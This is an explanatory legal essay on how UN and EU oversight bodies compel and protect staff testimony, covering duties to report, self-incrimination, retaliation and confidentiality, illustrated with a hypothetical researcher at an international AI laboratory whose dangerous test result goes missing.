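# Compelling and protecting staff testimony to internal oversight in international organizations

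## Why do international organizations both compel and protect staff testimony?

International organizations are bodies that states create by treaty, such as the United Nations (UN) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The institutions of the European Union (EU) are far more powerful but resemble them as employers. All of them hire staff under their own rules and investigate breaches themselves. Staff who know of a breach must report it and must answer the investigators' questions. In return, the organization promises that nobody will punish them for doing so. In the UN Secretariat, the part of the UN that works under the Secretary-General, Staff Rule 1.2(c) both obliges staff to report misconduct and cooperate with authorized investigations and forbids retaliation against those who comply. The UN's Ethics Office explains the rule in an article for the magazine UN Today, where it also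 concedes that the rule does little to calm people's fears.

International organizations both compel and protect staff testimony because of their unusual legal position. They have no police, so their investigators rely on staff members' contractual obligations. They are also largely immune from national courts, so staff who suffer retaliation for testifying can seldom sue them there. The organizations therefore have to protect staff themselves or expect them to disclose very little.

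### Investigation without police powers

Internal oversight is the office inside an organization that audits it and investigates its staff. In the UN Secretariat this is the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which the General Assembly, where all member states are represented, set up in 1994. Most of its investigations concern money or personal conduct. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) lists 421 investigation reports for 2025, of which 38 per cent involved sexual exploitation and abuse and 32 per cent involved fraud. In one group of cases, 57 staff members of the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had submitted 1,413 irregular medical insurance claims.

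Internal oversight could cover a suppressed safety finding as well as an inflated medical bill. The January 2015 edition of OIOS's *Investigations Manual* includes gross mismanagement and "risk of loss of life to staff or to others" among serious matters. OIOS still has discretion over which matters it investigates. Of the 846 reports of alleged misconduct in peacekeeping that it handled in 2025, it assigned 316 for investigation.

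According to the OIOS manual, OIOS is not a law enforcement agency and has no power of subpoena, so it cannot order people to testify or hand over documents under threat of a court penalty. It does have a right of prompt access to everyone who works under the organization's authority, and to all records and premises. Staff have a duty to cooperate under their employment contracts, and the employer can treat silence as misconduct. Lawyers call an answer given for that reason a compelled statement. The most severe penalty the employer can threaten is dismissal, which is enough to pressure most people to answer.

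OIOS also does not punish anyone. Its *How we investigate* describes the office's work as administrative fact-finding and leaves disciplinary decisions to others. If the facts point to misconduct, the case goes to the Office of Human Resources, which decides whether to open disciplinary proceedings, according to the United Nations' *Visualisation of the investigation and disciplinary process*. Where a crime may have occurred, OIOS can recommend that the UN's lawyers refer the case to national police or prosecutors.

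Investigators can insist on answers only from people who have a contract with the organization, so they cannot compel testimony from soldiers whom governments lend to peacekeeping missions. According to the manual, the soldiers' country has the primary responsibility for investigating them. Even when OIOS leads the inquiry, it relies on that country's government to instruct the contingent's commander to cooperate, and the country's laws may restrict what the commander hands over. An organization that borrowed scientists without making them its staff would probably have the same difficulty.

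### Immunity, and courts of one's own

International organizations have immunity so that the host country cannot control them through its courts. If those courts could seize an organization's files or overrule its decisions, the host would have far more say than the other members. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations therefore makes the UN immune from legal process unless it waives that immunity. As a result, a UN official in New York or Geneva who is dismissed unfairly generally cannot go to a labour court, as an employee of a private firm could.

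Administrative tribunals hear staff disputes with an international organization in place of national courts, and they can annul a decision or award compensation. They deal only with the employer's acts, so a staff member cannot use one to sue a ministry or a private company.

Officials have a narrower protection called functional immunity, which protects them from national legal process for what they say or do in an official capacity. It would cover an inspector's report that angered a government, but not her unpaid rent. The immunity exists for the organization's benefit, not the official's. The Secretary-General may waive it, and under the Convention has a duty to do so where the immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the UN's interests. An official therefore cannot count on immunity if her organization would rather not defend her.

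### Reporting, answering and being protected

Whistleblowing in international organizations involves two duties and a right, which arise at different times.

Under the duty to report, a staff member who learns of a breach of the rules must tell the responsible officials without being asked. The duty depends on there being a breach, or at least what looks like one.

Staff must answer investigators' questions once contacted. This duty applies to the subject, meaning the person under investigation (the EU's investigators say "person concerned"), and to witnesses, who are anyone else the investigators question. Witnesses must cooperate even if they reported nothing and did not want the matter reported.

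The duties bind a staff member from the day she signs her contract, but the right to protection from retaliation comes later. Retaliation means harming someone, or threatening to, because she reported wrongdoing or cooperated with investigators. The reporting or cooperation that entitles her to protection is called the protected activity. Some preventive help is available earlier, but the UN policy mainly applies once she has spoken and someone has taken, threatened or recommended harmful action against her.

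Much of what people would call speaking up earns no such protection. The article in UN Today gives the example of a staff member who corrects his supervisor in front of senior managers. The supervisor, embarrassed and angry, then refuses to approve his leave. Because the staff member has not reported misconduct, the policy against retaliation does not cover him. He may have a complaint of abuse of authority, but that falls under a different policy, which does not put the burden of proof on the employer in the same way. The Ethics Office argues that extending the stronger protection to every workplace quarrel would undermine its purpose. That is reasonable for a quarrel about leave, but the distinction is awkward for scientists, who usually first raise a problem in a meeting.

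### Who investigates, who judges and who pays

The UN's OIOS began work in 1994, and the Ethics Office followed in 2006 together with a new whistleblower policy. UN News (2006) reported that staff and delegates, coming out of the scandal over the Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, at first took the new office as an admission that the organization was corrupt. It also reported that the office was among the last items to get through that year's budget negotiations. The Ethics Office first determines whether a complaint of retaliation is plausible enough to investigate (the prima facie determination). If it is, OIOS investigates, and the Ethics Office then decides on the evidence whether retaliation took place.

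The EU's investigating body is the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF). It is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, but investigates independently. Many smaller organizations, and some large ones such as the WHO and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), send staff disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILOAT).

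| Body | Its part in a staff case | Who chooses its head or judges | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIOS | Investigates misconduct and retaliation in the UN Secretariat | The Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | UN member states, mostly through the regular and peacekeeping budgets |
| UN Ethics Office | Screens complaints of retaliation and rules on them after investigation | The Secretary-General | The UN, mainly from the same budgets |
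| OLAF | Investigates fraud against the EU and serious misconduct by EU staff | The European Commission, with a say for the Parliament and the Council | The EU budget |
| UN Dispute Tribunal and UN Appeals Tribunal | Hear UN staff disputes at first instance and on appeal | The General Assembly | The UN |
| ILOAT | Hears staff disputes for dozens of organizations | The International Labour Conference, the assembly of the ILO's members | The organizations that use it |
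| EU courts | The General Court hears staff cases; the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law | The governments of the EU member states, acting together | The EU budget |

The investigators at OIOS and the advisers in the Ethics Office are UN staff, and OLAF's investigators work for the Commission, so each office is independent only within the organization that employs its staff. OIOS's *Who we are* describes the office as "operationally independent under the authority of the Secretary-General". OIOS has several safeguards: nobody may forbid it an inquiry within its mandate, it reports to the General Assembly as well as to the Secretary-General, and its head serves a single five-year term and so cannot seek reappointment. The UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025) reaffirmed the single term. The Ethics Office is less separate from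 the Secretary-General, to whom its head is accountable under the bulletin that created the office (United Nations, 2005), although it now presents its annual report directly to the Assembly.

Budgets are a less visible way to control an oversight office. The first proposal for OIOS in 2026 was for $75.8 million and 292 posts, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025). About 35 per cent of the money was to come from the regular budget, to which every member state contributes; 46 per cent from other compulsory contributions, chiefly for peacekeeping; and the rest from extrabudgetary funds. In an addendum, the Committee reviewed a later plan, part of savings across the whole Secretariat, to remove 41 of the 264 OIOS posts under the regular budget and the peacekeeping support account, including 13 in investigations. OIOS received a record 2,051 cases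 in 2025, up from 1,765 two years earlier, according to the Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026). The Committee expected investigations to take longer as a result.

The cuts were in line with those elsewhere in the organization, and nothing in these papers suggests that anyone was targeting the investigators. But governments can cause delay without interfering in any case, and delay matters a great deal to someone on a two-year contract who is waiting for an answer. The UN Ethics Office, which handles complaints of retaliation, is smaller still. *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) reports that it had 12 posts and $2.6 million from the regular budget to serve an estimated 46,800 people in 2025.

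### Whose official is she?

Staff of an international organization are citizens of some country, and their governments may feel they have a claim on them. Article 100 of the Charter of the United Nations bars staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government or other outside authority, and it commits each member state not to try to influence them in their work. New staff repeat their commitment in a signed declaration, which UN Today's *Independence and impartiality of international civil servants* reproduces. Governments make their commitment by joining the UN, and Article 100 itself provides no penalty for a state that breaks it. Other organizations have similar clauses in their founding treaties.

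The arrangement is under most strain when officials are on secondment, serving in an international organization while their government or employer keeps a post for them at home. Some are paid by the organization, while others, including many of the national experts who work in the EU institutions, stay on their home employer's payroll. The International Civil Service Commission's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023) states that officials do not represent their governments, and that this "applies equally to those on secondment". The rule is clear, but seconded officials will still return to their home government or employer.

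### A researcher with a missing result

Suppose that several states founded an AI laboratory under a treaty and ran it together. No such laboratory exists, so any claim about how it would treat its staff is an inference from organizations that do. Suppose also that a member state has seconded a researcher to it for three years. Her unit tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. One test gives an alarming result. Some weeks later, she learns that the result is missing from the report management relied on when it approved continuing a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

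She does not know why the result was dropped. Her manager may have had good technical reasons to think the test faulty. In that case she has a scientific dissent, meaning that she disagrees with a technical finding but does not claim that anyone broke a rule. Or somebody may have dropped the result to keep the run on schedule, which would be misconduct under any sensible set of staff rules. She would need an investigation to find out, but she has to speak first to get one, and four things about doing so frighten her.

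Her manager writes her appraisal and has a say in whether her contract continues. Policies against retaliation are meant for cases like this, and the laboratory could act because it would employ both her and her manager.

The laboratory would have no authority over her next employer. Few places do this kind of work, and the people who run them tend to know one another. If she isn't offered a job, there is no decision for a tribunal to annul.

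She plans to return to a post in her own government, which may also have wanted the training run to go ahead. A clause like Article 100 would forbid the government to pressure her while she served, but the laboratory's tribunal would have no power over a ministry that later said it had no post for her.

The state that hosts the laboratory controls her right to live there and may treat what she knows as a matter of national security. Functional immunity would help if her report counted as an official act and the laboratory supported her. But the head of the laboratory, whose management approved the run, would probably decide whether to waive that immunity.

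## What must staff tell investigators, and what happens if they refuse?

Under duties to report and to answer investigators like those of the UN or the EU, speaking up would be only partly the decision of the researcher with the missing result. The two systems differ most on self-incrimination. A UN official must answer even when an honest answer would be incriminating, while an EU official may decline.

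### The duty to report

UN Staff Rule 1.2(c) requires staff to report "any breach of the Organization's regulations and rules". Read literally, that covers only breaches that have happened, but in a report to the General Assembly on discipline, the UN describes a duty to report possible misconduct, and the UN Dispute Tribunal referred to suspected misconduct in *UNDT/2024/025, O'Mullane* (2024). Staff can report to OIOS directly or to the head of their department, who must pass the information to OIOS. The rule sets no minimum level of seriousness and no deadline for reporting.

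Staff who make a report have no general right to learn the outcome. In *O'Mullane*, which concerned possible breaches of the UN's financial rules, the Tribunal reasoned that the injured party was the organization, not the man who reported them. That may be acceptable when a report concerns expenses. It would be much harder on a researcher whose main worry is whether the people approving a training run have seen a dangerous result, because she could do everything the rule required and never learn whether they had.

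The UN punishes staff for staying silent about misconduct. Its *Compendium of disciplinary measures* (2026), which summarizes the cases since July 2009 that ended in a disciplinary measure, lists "failure to report misconduct" as one of its nineteen categories.

In the EU, the duty to report comes from Article 22a of the Staff Regulations, the law that governs EU officials' employment. Officials must report facts they learn through their work that suggest possible illegal activity harmful to the Union's interests, or a serious failure by staff to meet their professional obligations. They must do so in writing and without delay, to their superior, their director-general, the institution's secretary-general or OLAF. This duty is narrower than the UN's because it excludes minor breaches, but it is more explicit that suspicion is enough.

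Neither duty would clearly apply on the day the researcher notices that the result is missing, because at that point she may have only a scientific disagreement. Any suspicion of misconduct would probably grow over several weeks, through a remark in a meeting or an odd date on a file, so it would be hard to say afterwards when she should have gone to the investigators.

### Who has to answer, and what they must hand over

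Two provisions of the UN's staff rules require cooperation with investigators. Staff Regulation 1.2(r), set by the General Assembly, requires staff to respond fully to officials authorized to investigate possible misuse of funds, waste or abuse. Staff Rule 1.2(c), issued by the Secretary-General, covers any authorized audit or investigation, so it would more clearly cover an inquiry into a suppressed test result. The substantive amendments listed for the current edition do not concern these duties (United Nations, 2024).

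The United Nations sets out the procedure in an administrative instruction, *Unsatisfactory conduct, investigations and the disciplinary process* (2017), which it still applies. Under it, a staff member's failure to cooperate may amount to misconduct. The instruction covers UN staff and those on loan or secondment from other organizations that share the UN's pay system. It does not cover consultants, individual contractors, interns or "gratis personnel" (people whom a government or other body lends to the UN without charge). Their own terms of service govern them.

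An organization can close that gap by contract. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) did this in its *Guidelines on Conducting Investigations and Preparing Investigation Reports* (2012), which extended the duty to cooperate to consultants, translators, interns and UN Volunteers. The seconded researcher's duty would depend largely on the terms of her secondment. If she had a staff contract with the laboratory, she would owe it the same answers as other staff. If her ministry lent her and kept paying her, she might owe only what the loan agreement required.

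The UN's definition of a staff member includes former staff, but the UN has little power over them. Someone who resigns during a misconduct investigation cannot return to a UN job unless she agrees to cooperate until the investigation ends. The UN can also withhold an estimated financial loss from her final pay. Neither measure would matter to a scientist who has taken no money and has a job waiting elsewhere. The UN says it typically closes cases when the person leaves, unless it has an interest in continuing. In a leak inquiry at the OPCW, one inspector declined an interview and the investigators went ahead without him.

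Staff must hand over any records, documents, computer equipment or other information that investigators request, if it is under their own control or the organization's. That wording could cover a private phone or a notebook kept at home. Investigators may not use the confidential files of the Ethics Office, the Ombudsman (who mediates in workplace disputes), the Office of Staff Legal Assistance or the medical service. If they find such records on a staff member's laptop, they must remove them from the case file. The main exceptions are investigations of the office itself and, for all but the Ombudsman's files, written consent. Staff can therefore usually seek advice from these offices before an interview without creating evidence against themselves.

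EU staff have a comparable duty. In 1999 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a model decision for each institution to adopt. Under it, staff must cooperate fully with OLAF and supply all useful information and explanations. Regulation 883/2013, which governs OLAF's investigations, gives the office access to the institutions' premises and information without notice. The 2020 amendment also lets OLAF inspect privately owned devices that staff use for work, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that their contents are relevant.

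The EU's Staff Regulations apply to permanent officials, and most of the same obligations extend to temporary and contract staff. Seconded national experts come under separate decisions of the institutions. Some internal rules include them expressly: the draft whistleblowing rules in the European Ombudsman's *Overview of the remarks received in the context of the Ombudsman's invitation* (2015) applied to everyone working in her office, including seconded national officials and trainees. (The European Ombudsman examines complaints about maladministration in the EU institutions.)

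### A witness who was too vague

Employers can easily prove outright refusal, but they have more difficulty with a witness who turns up and says very little. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Joseph Brown v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) deals with such a witness.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, travel restrictions stranded several staff of a UN peacekeeping force in Entebbe, Uganda. Brown, a security officer, kept a list of where they were staying. One of them, who worked in conduct and discipline, claimed expenses for a hotel while living in rented apartments. OIOS interviewed Brown under oath as a witness in March 2021. He said he did not have enough information to say where his colleague had been living, and a week later he sent in reports that named the hotel. The Tribunal found that he had repeatedly visited the apartments, collected his colleague from home and attended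 a party there. He did not admit knowing this until April, after OIOS had told him that he was now a subject of the investigation.

The UN dismissed the colleague. It gave Brown a written censure and moved Brown down two steps on the salary scale. The Dispute Tribunal annulled Brown's penalty. The judge thought that Brown might well have forgotten details of meetings held many months earlier, and that being careful about statements that could harm a colleague was not a failure to cooperate.

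The Appeals Tribunal reversed the decision. It held that a witness must give a full and truthful account of what he knows, whether or not he learned it through his job. It inferred that Brown had withheld the information deliberately, because repeated visits and a party only months earlier are hard to forget, and he had mentioned none of them until he was under investigation and faced with the evidence. Whether he had meant to help with the fraud did not matter, because the UN had charged him only with failing to cooperate. Brown said the interview lasted a few minutes and consisted of two questions from an aggressive and vague investigator, but the Tribunal gave more weight to the week he had afterwards to check his records.

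The penalty was fairly mild, but the officials who imposed it considered it to be at the severe end of the range for this type of conduct. This suggests that the UN seldom dismisses staff for poor cooperation alone, although this is only one case and the rules allow dismissal. The delay may have been a heavier burden than the penalty, since more than four and a half years passed between Brown's first interview and the final judgment.

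The standard would demand a lot of a scientist. If investigators asked the researcher whether she knew why a result was missing, she could not safely reply that reporting was somebody else's job. She would have to describe the conversation in which her manager complained about the schedule, even if she was unsure what the complaint meant, but she would not have to present a suspicion as a fact.

### Silence, self-incrimination and counsel

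Critics of OIOS have long complained about how few rights interviewees have. In his 2018 annotations to the UN judgment *Nouinou -v- Secretary-General*, Gallo wrote that UN staff have no right to remain silent, no protection against self-incrimination and no right to a lawyer at the interview. Gallo is a former OIOS staff member who took the UN to its own tribunal, so he is not a neutral source. UN Today's *Is our investigations process fit for purpose* makes the same complaint in more measured terms.

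The critics are right that the duty to cooperate has no exception for answers that would incriminate the speaker. If a staff member misses an interview without a satisfactory explanation or withholds information, the UN may draw an adverse inference, meaning that it may count this against her. To dismiss her, it still needs clear and convincing evidence of misconduct. For lesser penalties, it must show that misconduct was more likely than not.

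Neither the subject of a UN investigation nor a witness is entitled to have a lawyer in the interview, and a subject may bring only a colleague, who must keep quiet. The right to counsel begins later, when the UN issues written allegations. The Appeals Tribunal accepted this arrangement in *Akello* (2013), holding that only limited due process rights apply during an investigation and that the full set begins with the disciplinary process. It had given part of the justification in *Molari* (2011), where it said that disciplinary cases are not criminal and nobody's liberty is at stake.

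Other parts of the criticism go too far. Gallo claimed that staff who report misconduct have no right to protection from retaliation, but Staff Rule 1.2(c) forbids retaliation in the same paragraph that creates the duty, though it is fair to question how well this protects staff in practice. He also warned that uncooperative staff risk punishment by the managers they have accused. But if OIOS investigates, the head of the department must withdraw, and human resources officials handle any charges. The danger is more realistic when OIOS sends a case back, because the subject's head of department then decides whether to investigate and appoints the investigators. The article in UN Today wrongly denies that accused staff have any right to produce evidence. The United Nations instruction lets a subject name witnesses and submit documents within two weeks of the interview.

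EU staff have more protection because Article 9(2) of Regulation 883/2013 gives everyone OLAF interviews, including witnesses, the right to avoid self-incrimination. Staff must still cooperate on questions that do not incriminate them. Subjects may also bring a person of their choice, including a lawyer.

Under EU rules, OLAF must also stop an interview if evidence emerges that the witness may have been involved, and inform him of his rights as a subject. It may not use his earlier statements against him until he has had a chance to comment on them. In a 2017 case before the UN Dispute Tribunal, a staff member argued that the UN had treated him unfairly by basing a reprimand on his answers from a first interview, when he was only a witness and did not have a subject's safeguards. The EU rule would have addressed at least part of his complaint.

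| Question | UN Secretariat | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| What must staff report? | Any breach of the rules, including suspected misconduct | Possible illegal activity harmful to the EU, and serious breaches of staff duties |
| To whom? | Head of department or OIOS | Superior, director-general, secretary-general or OLAF, in writing |
| Who must answer investigators? | Current and former staff; others according to their contracts | Officials, temporary staff and contract staff; seconded national experts under separate decisions |
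| What must they hand over? | Any requested records, devices or information under their control | All useful information; OLAF may inspect private devices used for work if it has grounds |
| May they refuse to incriminate themselves? | No | Yes, whether subject or witness |
| Is there a right to a lawyer at the interview? | No | Yes for subjects, no for witnesses |
| What can a breach of these duties cost? | Anything from a written censure to dismissal | Anything from a written warning to removal from post |
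| What limits the later use of their answers? | Nothing in the instruction on investigations | OLAF must hear a witness who becomes a subject before using earlier statements against him |

### When a prosecutor gets the statement

The argument that nobody's liberty is at stake holds only while the matter remains inside the organization. If OIOS recommends referring a case to national authorities, it sends a copy of its report to the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, and interview records may accompany the report. The UN states that it refers credible allegations of crime to national authorities for possible prosecution, but the article in UN Today gives the impression that potentially criminal matters largely stay inside the UN for reasons of confidentiality. Either way, the instruction contains no guarantee that a witness's words will stay inside the UN. The UN can refuse to release its files,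 but it can also waive that protection, just as it can waive her functional immunity.

Staff who have not committed theft or fraud may also need to worry about this. Suppose the researcher copied the missing result onto her own laptop because she feared someone would delete it. She may have broken the host country's secrecy laws. An investigator would naturally ask how she got the copy, and the UN's rules would require her to explain.

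How prosecutors can use the explanation depends on the country. In the United States, the rule for public employees comes from *Garrity v. New Jersey*, a 1967 Supreme Court case. Officials investigating the fixing of traffic tickets told police officers that they could refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but would lose their jobs if they refused. The officers talked, and prosecutors used some of their answers to convict them of conspiracy. The Court overturned the convictions because officers forced to choose between losing their jobs and incriminating themselves had not spoken freely. A year later, in *Gardner v. Broderick*, it indicated that a public employer may dismiss someone for refusing to answer narrow questions about his duties, as long as it does not make him give up his protection against the later use of his answers. American public employers can therefore require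 truthful answers. Prosecutors cannot then use those answers as evidence of the crime the employee has described, but this protection does not cover lies.

European human rights law reaches a similar result through the right to a fair trial. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness during a disputed takeover in 1986. British government inspectors questioned him under a statute that allowed a court to punish refusal to answer with up to two years in prison. At his trial for fraud-related offences, the prosecution read transcripts of the interviews to the jury over three days. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this use of the transcripts had made the trial unfair, but it did not object to the questioning itself.

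The *Saunders* judgment does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. So a prosecutor could probably use the file on the researcher's laptop, even if he could not use her account of how it got there.

Neither case involved an international organization. The closest American authority is *United States v. Allen* (2017), in which a federal appeals court in New York threw out two bankers' convictions because the prosecution had relied on a witness who had read testimony they were compelled to give a British regulator. The court held that the constitutional ban on using compelled testimony applies in American trials even when a foreign government compelled it. A UN official on trial in New York could argue that OIOS had compelled her answers in the same way. Prosecutors would reply that the UN is not a government, and that the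 bankers had faced prison for refusing while she faced only the loss of her job. *Garrity* helps her on the second point, because the police officers in that case had also faced only the loss of their jobs. The European Court might be harder to persuade that the threat of dismissal counts as compulsion.

The UN has no equivalent rule of its own, so a witness has to answer and hope that a national court will later exclude the answer. The EU instead lets her decline the question, which is important because OLAF's reports can serve as evidence in national criminal trials on the same terms as reports by a country's own administrative inspectors. The EU's Court of Justice has also moved towards protecting silence more generally. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, it held that individuals may refuse to give regulators answers that could expose them to criminal or punitive penalties,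 but they may not refuse to attend.

A joint laboratory would probably have member states on both sides of this divide. Unless its treaty addressed this difference, the same compelled interview might be worthless to a prosecutor in one member state and decisive in another.

### Should staff have to speak at all?

Requiring staff to testify gives reluctant witnesses an excuse. A junior researcher who tells investigators about her manager can truthfully say that she had no choice, and colleagues may resent her less than if she had volunteered. The requirement also commits the organization to its promise to protect witnesses, because it is difficult to order people to speak and then abandon them when they suffer for it.

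A duty to report also addresses silence among bystanders. Several people in the laboratory would probably know about the missing result, including the engineer who ran the test and whoever assembled the report, and each could reasonably expect another to raise it. The duty makes each of them answerable for staying quiet, and an investigator who finds one can ask who else knew.

But people who speak under threat tend to speak carefully. The Dispute Tribunal had some sympathy for Brown's caution about statements that might hurt a colleague. The appeal judgment has made such caution riskier, though staff are no less tempted by it. OIOS caught Brown because it had messages and emails to compare with his answers. If the only evidence had been a private conversation, he could probably have claimed to remember nothing. Compulsion therefore works best when there are records to check testimony against,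 and a manager who wants a test result to disappear may well give the instruction orally.

The duty to report can also deter staff who have already waited. A staff member who comes forward after six months admits that she broke the rules for most of that time. The EU's requirement to report "without delay" makes the admission plainer, but the UN's rule carries the same risk. The European Ombudsman's draft rules partly addressed this problem: if a person took part in serious misconduct and then reported it, the report would count in their favour in any disciplinary procedure. An organization that valued learning of dangers more than prompt reporting could go further and promise not to discipline anyone merely for reporting late.

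Some critics would drop the legal duty to report. When the Ombudsman invited comments on her draft internal rules on whistleblowing in 2014, she received nine responses, from transparency groups, whistleblower associations, former whistleblowers and a French public authority. Many wanted the rules to say that staff were expected or invited to report, so that reporting would be a moral duty rather than a legal one. She replied that the Staff Regulations make whistleblowing a legal obligation and that her rules had to follow them.

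That reasoning is hard to fault legally, but it doesn't address the merits of the objection, which was really one for the EU's legislators. She also saw no need for the rules to provide for anonymous reports, because staff are obliged to report, although she promised to examine any that arrived. But the two are compatible, since the UN has both a legal duty to report and a route for anonymous information, which must go to OIOS.

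The case for requiring staff to answer investigators' questions is stronger than the case for requiring them to report misconduct. A witness in an interview knows what the investigators are asking about and can explain that answering was required. Someone deciding whether to report has to work out alone whether a rule has been broken, and a penalty for failing to report would fall on people who hesitated, some with good reason. Requiring answers would also be easier to defend at the UN if it adopted something like the *Garrity* rule and released statements to national authorities only on condition that they did not use them against the witness.

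## How confidential is an interview with internal investigators?

Investigators at both OIOS and OLAF must keep a witness's name from people who don't need to know it. But if the case leads to a disciplinary charge, the accused has a strong claim to see the evidence, and in a small team the evidence may identify the witness even without her name.

### From the invitation to the archive

Suppose the researcher with the missing result worked for an EU institution and OLAF wanted to interview her as a witness. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), she would get at least 24 hours' notice, while a person concerned gets at least ten working days. OLAF can shorten either period if the person agrees or the matter is urgent, but in urgent cases a person concerned must still get 24 hours. The UN's 2017 instruction on investigations sets no comparable minimum, and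 a subject may not learn that he is under investigation until the interview begins. Short notice leaves a witness little time to get advice, but she may prefer it because her manager has less time to spot an unusual appointment.

A witness normally meets the investigators alone or with an interpreter, because only the subject of an investigation has the right to bring a companion. This is uncomfortable, but it means nobody from her unit hears what she says.

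OIOS commonly makes an audio recording. OLAF draws up a written record, and the witness may read it and then approve it or add observations. A person concerned receives a copy. A witness is entitled only to see the record, but if she later becomes a person concerned, she can ask for copies of her earlier statements. She should read the record carefully, because other people will rely on it, and ask the investigators then to leave out details that could identify her and that the case does not need, such as the date of a private conversation.

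Investigators ordinarily tell a witness not to discuss the interview. In the EU, each institution's rules on cooperating with OLAF must also protect the confidentiality of the investigation. The instruction not to discuss the interview makes it harder for a subject and his friends to agree on a story, but it also prevents a witness from asking colleagues whether the investigators have called them too. It would be unreasonable to read it as forbidding a conversation with a lawyer or an ethics adviser, and an organization could remove any doubt by stating in the invitation that such conversations are allowed.

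An interviewee's employer may already know about the investigation. OLAF must inform an institution whenever it investigates on the institution's premises or consults its documents. It must also inform the institution when one of its officials may be a person concerned, though OLAF's Director-General can postpone this in exceptional cases. If OLAF decides not to investigate a report, even one about a manager, it may pass the information to the institution, after agreeing "if appropriate" on ways to protect the source.

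When UN human resources officials bring charges based on an OIOS report, they send the accused the allegations and the supporting evidence. If the accused appeals, the judges also read the file, and their published judgment may describe what a witness said.

Under General Assembly resolution 59/272, adopted in 2004, any member state is also entitled to request an OIOS report that has not been submitted to the Assembly. The head of OIOS may edit the report to protect confidentiality or due process, and may withhold it in extraordinary circumstances, but must give the state reasons. If a joint laboratory copied this rule, the state requesting the report might be the one that had seconded the researcher.

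OLAF sends its reports to the institution concerned or to national authorities, depending on the follow-up it recommends. Where it recommends action by prosecutors or courts, the person investigated may request the parts of the report that relate to him. The recipients have twelve months to object, and if none does, OLAF must grant access. The provision preserves the confidentiality of "whistle-blowers and informants" but doesn't mention witnesses who merely answered questions, so they would have to rely on the general rules on confidentiality and data protection.

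A subject may also try to use data protection law, which ordinarily gives people access to information about themselves. In *What you should know about anti-fraud procedures*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises the institution to weigh the interests of informants and the accused before deciding when to grant access and how much.

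Organizations tend to remove names from what outsiders see, such as annual reports and summaries of disciplinary cases. The working file has to keep them, because investigators can't defend their findings without knowing who said what. OLAF may keep personal data for up to 15 years after it dismisses a case, according to the notice on its online reporting system.

Witnesses cannot enforce every practice that investigators usually follow. According to its foreword, the 2015 OIOS manual is advisory and creates no substantive rights. OLAF's new guidelines for investigators, in force since 1 January 2026, are instructions to its own staff, and the Regulation prevails over them.

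Even the Regulation gives witnesses weaker remedies than subjects. Only a subject, or "person concerned", may complain to the Controller of procedural guarantees, an independent official who checks whether OLAF has respected people's rights. A witness whose name OLAF leaked would have to go to the EDPS, the European Ombudsman or the EU courts, the more general routes that *The Protection of Fundamental Rights and Procedural Guarantees in OLAF Investigations* describes.

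### What OIOS promised

The United Nations' *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994), the bulletin that created OIOS, requires the office to receive and handle reports from staff "in complete confidence". Only designated officials may receive the reports, and leaking them is misconduct. OIOS may disclose a person's identity only where administrative, disciplinary or judicial proceedings require it, "and only with their consent". The same protection covers people who give OIOS information or otherwise cooperate with it, including witnesses.

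Under this wording, the researcher would have to answer OIOS's questions but could refuse to let it name her. The bulletin does not settle what would happen to the case if she refused. OIOS might find other evidence, or the UN might have to drop a charge it could not prove without her.

The promise has an exception for false reports. Someone who sends OIOS a false report, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, loses the right to withhold consent and may face discipline. An honest mistake does not have this effect.

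OIOS may also use confidential information in official reports if it does not attribute the information to its source "directly or indirectly". A strict reading would rule out any detail that only one person could have known. But the bulletin contains no test for indirect attribution, and an investigator who doesn't know the team may not recognize such a detail.

The UN was more cautious in its later policy on retaliation, which covers reports to heads of department and human resources as well as to OIOS. The policy requires the administration to protect a person's identity "to the maximum extent possible". This is closer to what an organization can deliver, but it would reassure a frightened witness less than a right to refuse.

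### Anonymous and confidential reports

Investigators know who wrote a confidential report and undertake not to reveal the name, whereas even they do not know who wrote an anonymous one. The 1994 bulletin refers to protecting the "anonymity" of staff, but most of its safeguards concern confidentiality, since OIOS would need consent to disclose a name only if it knew the name.

According to OLAF's *Privacy Notice for Selections* (2018), people can report to OLAF anonymously through its online Fraud Notification System or give their name and email address on a web form. OLAF can open an investigation based on anonymous information if it gives rise to sufficient suspicion.

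Writing anonymously protects a staff member from careless or disloyal investigators, because they cannot leak a name they never had. But they may also be unable to ask her further questions. If a researcher wrote only that a test result had disappeared, investigators would need to know which test it was, where the original file might be and who had compiled the report. An anonymous writer has to anticipate those questions, and each answer she includes makes her easier to identify.

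She also cannot stay anonymous to an investigator who interviews her. If OIOS opened a case because of her unsigned report, it might call her as one of several witnesses and ask whether she wrote it. The bulletin does not forbid the question, and under the standard in *Brown* she would have to answer truthfully. An organization that wants anonymous reports should tell its investigators not to ask witnesses whether they wrote them.

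Confidentiality also makes it harder to establish the facts. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), which reviews organizations across the UN system, collected complainants' accounts for one of its reports but could not check them with the organizations concerned because it had to protect the complainants' identities. An inspector assessing a whole system can accept that limitation more easily than an investigator who has to decide whether one manager suppressed a result.

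### The accused person's right to answer

An accused manager needs more than the text of the charge to defend himself. If he knew who had described the conversation about the schedule, he might be able to show that she wasn't there, or that she had applied for his job. Without a name, he can do little except deny the account. He also needs to know which result the investigators think he dropped before he can give any good technical reasons he had for dropping it.

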